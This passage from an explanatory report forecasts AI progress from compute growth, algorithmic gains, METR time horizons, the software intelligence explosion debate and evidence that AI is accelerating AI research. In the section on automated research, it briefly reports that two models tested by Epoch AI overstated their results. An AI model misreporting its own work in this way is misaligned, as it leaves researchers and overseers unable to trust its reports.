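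The same slope gives an estimate of algorithmic progress, because any growth in the horizon that compute cannot explain must come from better algorithms. The estimate is about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2-fold to 37-fold. It includes gains from reinforcement learning, which estimates based on pretraining loss leave out.

### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plans

Whitfill and colleagues based their projection of future compute on OpenAI's spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. They assumed that FLOP per dollar would keep rising at its 2018–2025 rate, and that compute after 2030 would grow as it did in the last projected year. In this projection, compute stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

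The one-month horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same horizon arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. The delay is longer at 80% because that horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so it has further to grow when the slowdown begins. For the same reason, a slowdown hardly affects milestones the models are about to reach.

If the curve flattens at high compute, the delays are longer. A one-week horizon comes seven years late, compared with two in the main forecast.

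Compute has kept growing since then, so the slowdown forecast has not yet been tested. But the baseline, in which the horizon doubles every seven months, was too slow. Starting from GPT-5, the horizon would have reached 17 hours in April 2027 at that rate, and it got there about a year earlier. This comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between. If the horizon keeps doubling every 129 days, it will reach a working month around June 2027.

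Growth in compute does not explain the difference. If the horizon grew 3.3-fold a year while compute grew fourfold, the formula would require compute to grow almost tenfold a year for the horizon to grow sevenfold. Estimates of the annual growth in frontier training compute range from 3.5-fold to fivefold. The multiplier has therefore changed, although the forecast assumes that it is constant.

Reasoning models and large-scale reinforcement learning are the most likely cause of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that METR's time horizon began to grow about 40% faster in October 2024, when laboratories were starting to use these methods. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures. That measure was a coding test that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on it.

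*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large part of the compute budget. Capability scores had shown no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record and above the trend for reasoning models, though they caution that this is one data point.

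### How much compute could grow by 2030

The formula's usefulness depends on the compute forecast that goes into it. In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI considered limits from power, chips, data and delays inside the computers, and estimated that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be feasible by the end of the decade. That is 213 times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Reaching it by the end of 2030 would require compute to grow about 3.5-fold a year, close to the rate since GPT-3.

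Cheaper chips would supply only a small part of this. If price-performance improved 49% a year, it would rise 5.6-fold over the period, and the run would still need hardware time costing 38 times as much. Chip supply is another difficulty. If the largest run grew 3.5-fold a year while quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity kept growing at their recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, the share of new capacity the run needs would more than quadruple by the end of 2030.

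A forecaster should therefore consider several rates. The next table assumes that the recent horizon trend belongs to fourfold growth in compute, and applies the proportional rule to slower growth:

| Compute growth per year | Doubling time, from the seven-month trend | Doubling time, from the 129-day trend | From 16 hours to a working month on the faster trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 7 months | 4.2 months | 14 months |
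| 2.5× (growth of new AI capacity) | 11 months | 6.4 months | 22 months |
| 2× | 14 months | 8.5 months | 29 months |
| 1.49× (constant budget) | 24 months | 15 months | 50 months |

Uncertainty about the past trend affects the forecast nearly as much as uncertainty about compute. The horizon would double about as quickly under the faster trend with twofold growth in compute as under the slower trend with threefold growth.

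### If researchers limit progress instead

In the second equation, only experimental compute improves algorithms, and researchers do not appear. Whitfill and colleagues adopted this assumption because it is plausible and keeps the mathematics simple, but they acknowledge that it is contestable. This assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would improve AI algorithms, the better systems would improve them faster still, and progress would keep accelerating without additional chips.

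Their appendix relaxes the assumption by replacing *E* with a mixture of compute and research labour *L*:

E^(1−α) × L^α

With α at about 0.67 and OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth would reduce horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The change is small because staff grew much more slowly than compute.

AI labour could grow far faster. If a laboratory's research labour, human and AI together, rose tenfold a year while its compute stayed fixed, then with the same values algorithmic efficiency would rise 4.3-fold a year and the horizon 1.9-fold. In the compute-only version, neither would grow. The disagreement between the two views is therefore mostly about whether many more researchers, or much better ones, could find improvements with the same number of experiments.

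The number of AI workers is unlikely to be the obstacle. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes an estimate that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 to 170 million frontier-model agents at once. Those chips also have to serve customers and train models, but a laboratory would need only a tiny fraction of them to run more agents than it has human staff. It is harder to determine whether the agents would have good enough ideas and enough compute to test them.

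### Davidson on scale-dependent algorithms

Whether the feedback runs away depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. In Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, the relevant quantity is

r = (growth rate of algorithmic efficiency) / (growth rate of research inputs)

If doubling the research effort more than doubles efficiency, *r* is above 1. The same chips can then run more than twice as many AI researchers, so each doubling comes sooner than the last. If *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last and the process fades. The values in Whitfill's appendix imply an *r* of 0.95 × 0.67, or about 0.64, when compute is fixed. That is below 1, but both inputs are rough, and the calculation ignores the possibility that better algorithms also produce more talented AI researchers.

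Scale-dependent algorithms could make *r* look higher than it is. Davidson imagines a mixture-of-experts design that saves almost no compute in a small training run but makes a large run four times as efficient. If a company discovers the design and then scales up its compute a thousandfold, it will record a fourfold algorithmic gain. During a software explosion, compute would hardly grow, so the same discovery would bring only the small gain. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, and results like this are therefore evidence against a software explosion.

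Davidson accepts this but thinks the effect is small, because companies probably compare each year's algorithms with the previous year's rather than with those from a decade ago. Again using invented numbers, he describes a company that trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 algorithms would need 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, so the company records a gain of about 3.3. A fair test at fixed compute would use the 2026 algorithms to train a model with only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5.

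The correction removes about a quarter of the measured progress on a logarithmic scale. That would not matter much if *r* were 2, but it would lower an estimate of 1.2 to about 0.9 and change the prediction from an explosion to a fizzle. The argument also depends on Davidson's guess about how companies measure their progress. He asks them to publish the results of the comparison at fixed compute, which would settle this part of the dispute better than more reconstructions from old papers.

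### Evidence from automated research

The most demanding test is whether AI can invent something without human help. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to develop a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite running thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both also overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They had already been exposed to the method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent.

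AI can speed up research long before it can do research alone. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a pilot on a single task, and these models do best on tasks like this one, where a computer can time the result.

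The broadest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which Whitfill co-wrote with three others. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks on internal test scores, compute and staffing data, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, mostly because AI helped human researchers.

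The public part of the evidence is that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's version of the Epoch index before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including other laboratories' models lowers the ratio to 1.4. METR thinks 1.4 could be closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and then caught up, or too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models to these tests.

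The estimate depends on models that outsiders cannot use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone would fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

nostalgebraist suggests that the change in slope may instead reflect the gain from reasoning and reinforcement learning that OpenAI had in 2024, reaching Anthropic a year later. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused OpenAI's speed-up. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. The data so far fit both a one-time jump in Anthropic's pace and an acceleration in which each gain speeds up the next. In the first case, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress at the old pace. In the second, a model by the AI Futures Project,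 a forecasting group, gives four to five years of progress in 2027.

### Whether compute also grew faster

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. This is consistent with the modest training runs used for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The industry's supply of new computing capacity did not accelerate over the period either.

Training is only part of research compute, though. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a laboratory whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

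labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI doubles the effective labour and the laboratory also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. With research compute fixed, the doubled labour would have raised progress only 1.46-fold. Multiplying METR's 80% by labour's 55% share gives 44% as the part of the acceleration due to AI.

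Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. His split also assumes that more compute does not get harder to get as the laboratory expands, but in practice the laboratory has to buy chips or take them from training and customers. METR saw internal compute data, but outsiders cannot check how much compute went into experiments.

A lasting doubling in the pace of progress would still be hard to explain by compute alone. In the compute-only version of Whitfill's model, if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, experimental compute would have to grow about seventyfold a year to double the pace permanently. A single large increase could produce a shorter burst, and one year of data shows no more than that. Most plausibly, AI assistance and additional experiments both contributed, but the published evidence cannot determine how much each did.

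Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for capabilities progress at twice the earlier pace, which applies only if the doubling is plausibly due to AI and not to compute or other inputs (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Cotra thought that METR's findings already met it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on expectations for future models, not observations of current ones.

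### A procedure for forecasters

A forecast should start with compute, because that is the most predictable part. The data centres under construction set a rough upper limit on computing capacity for about two years. Beyond that, the forecaster has to guess at revenue and investment, and should use a range that includes budgets staying constant. The forecaster should also estimate compute for training, experiments and running agents separately, because each affects progress differently.

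The forecaster next converts compute growth into horizon growth with the proportional rule, once with the seven-month trend and once with the 129-day trend. Whitfill and colleagues have published a web tool that does this for any path of compute or spending. This gives a forecast for the case in which compute limits research. For the opposite case, the forecaster can add AI labour to the model and see how far the date moves. If the two dates are close, the dispute about automated research does not matter for the decision at hand.

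These quantities are worth tracking:

| Quantity | Recent value | What it helps to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | 1.49× a year | The compute that a constant budget will buy |
| Spending on compute | About 4× a year at Anthropic | Training and experiments over the next year or two |
| Data-centre power under construction | Leading sites near a gigawatt | The upper limit about two years ahead |
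| Time horizon at 50% and 80% | Roughly 17 hours at 50% in April 2026 | The length of checkable software tasks that agents can do |
| Cost of a fixed level of AI performance | Falling about 13-fold a year | When an existing ability becomes cheap enough to use widely |
| Gain from new algorithms at unchanged compute | Unpublished | Whether progress would continue if compute stopped growing |

The cost figure comes from Epoch AI research that Stewart summarises. The cost falls much faster than the price of computation because algorithms are also improving.

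An actual slowdown in compute growth would be the best test of this approach. If a laboratory's research compute levelled off for a year and its models' horizon kept doubling at the old rate, the compute-only model would be wrong. If the horizon's growth slowed in proportion within a few months, despite better AI researchers, the case for a software explosion would be much weaker. The forecaster should write down the expected doubling time beforehand, since it is easy to find an excuse for either result afterwards.

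Forecasters cannot use compute to predict when someone will think of an advance as important as the transformer, or whether customers will keep paying for larger models. Compute is also a poor guide to how well models will do work that nobody can score automatically. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial improvement on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's capability index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. To find out when a model meets that standard, an employer has to keep testing new models on the actual work.
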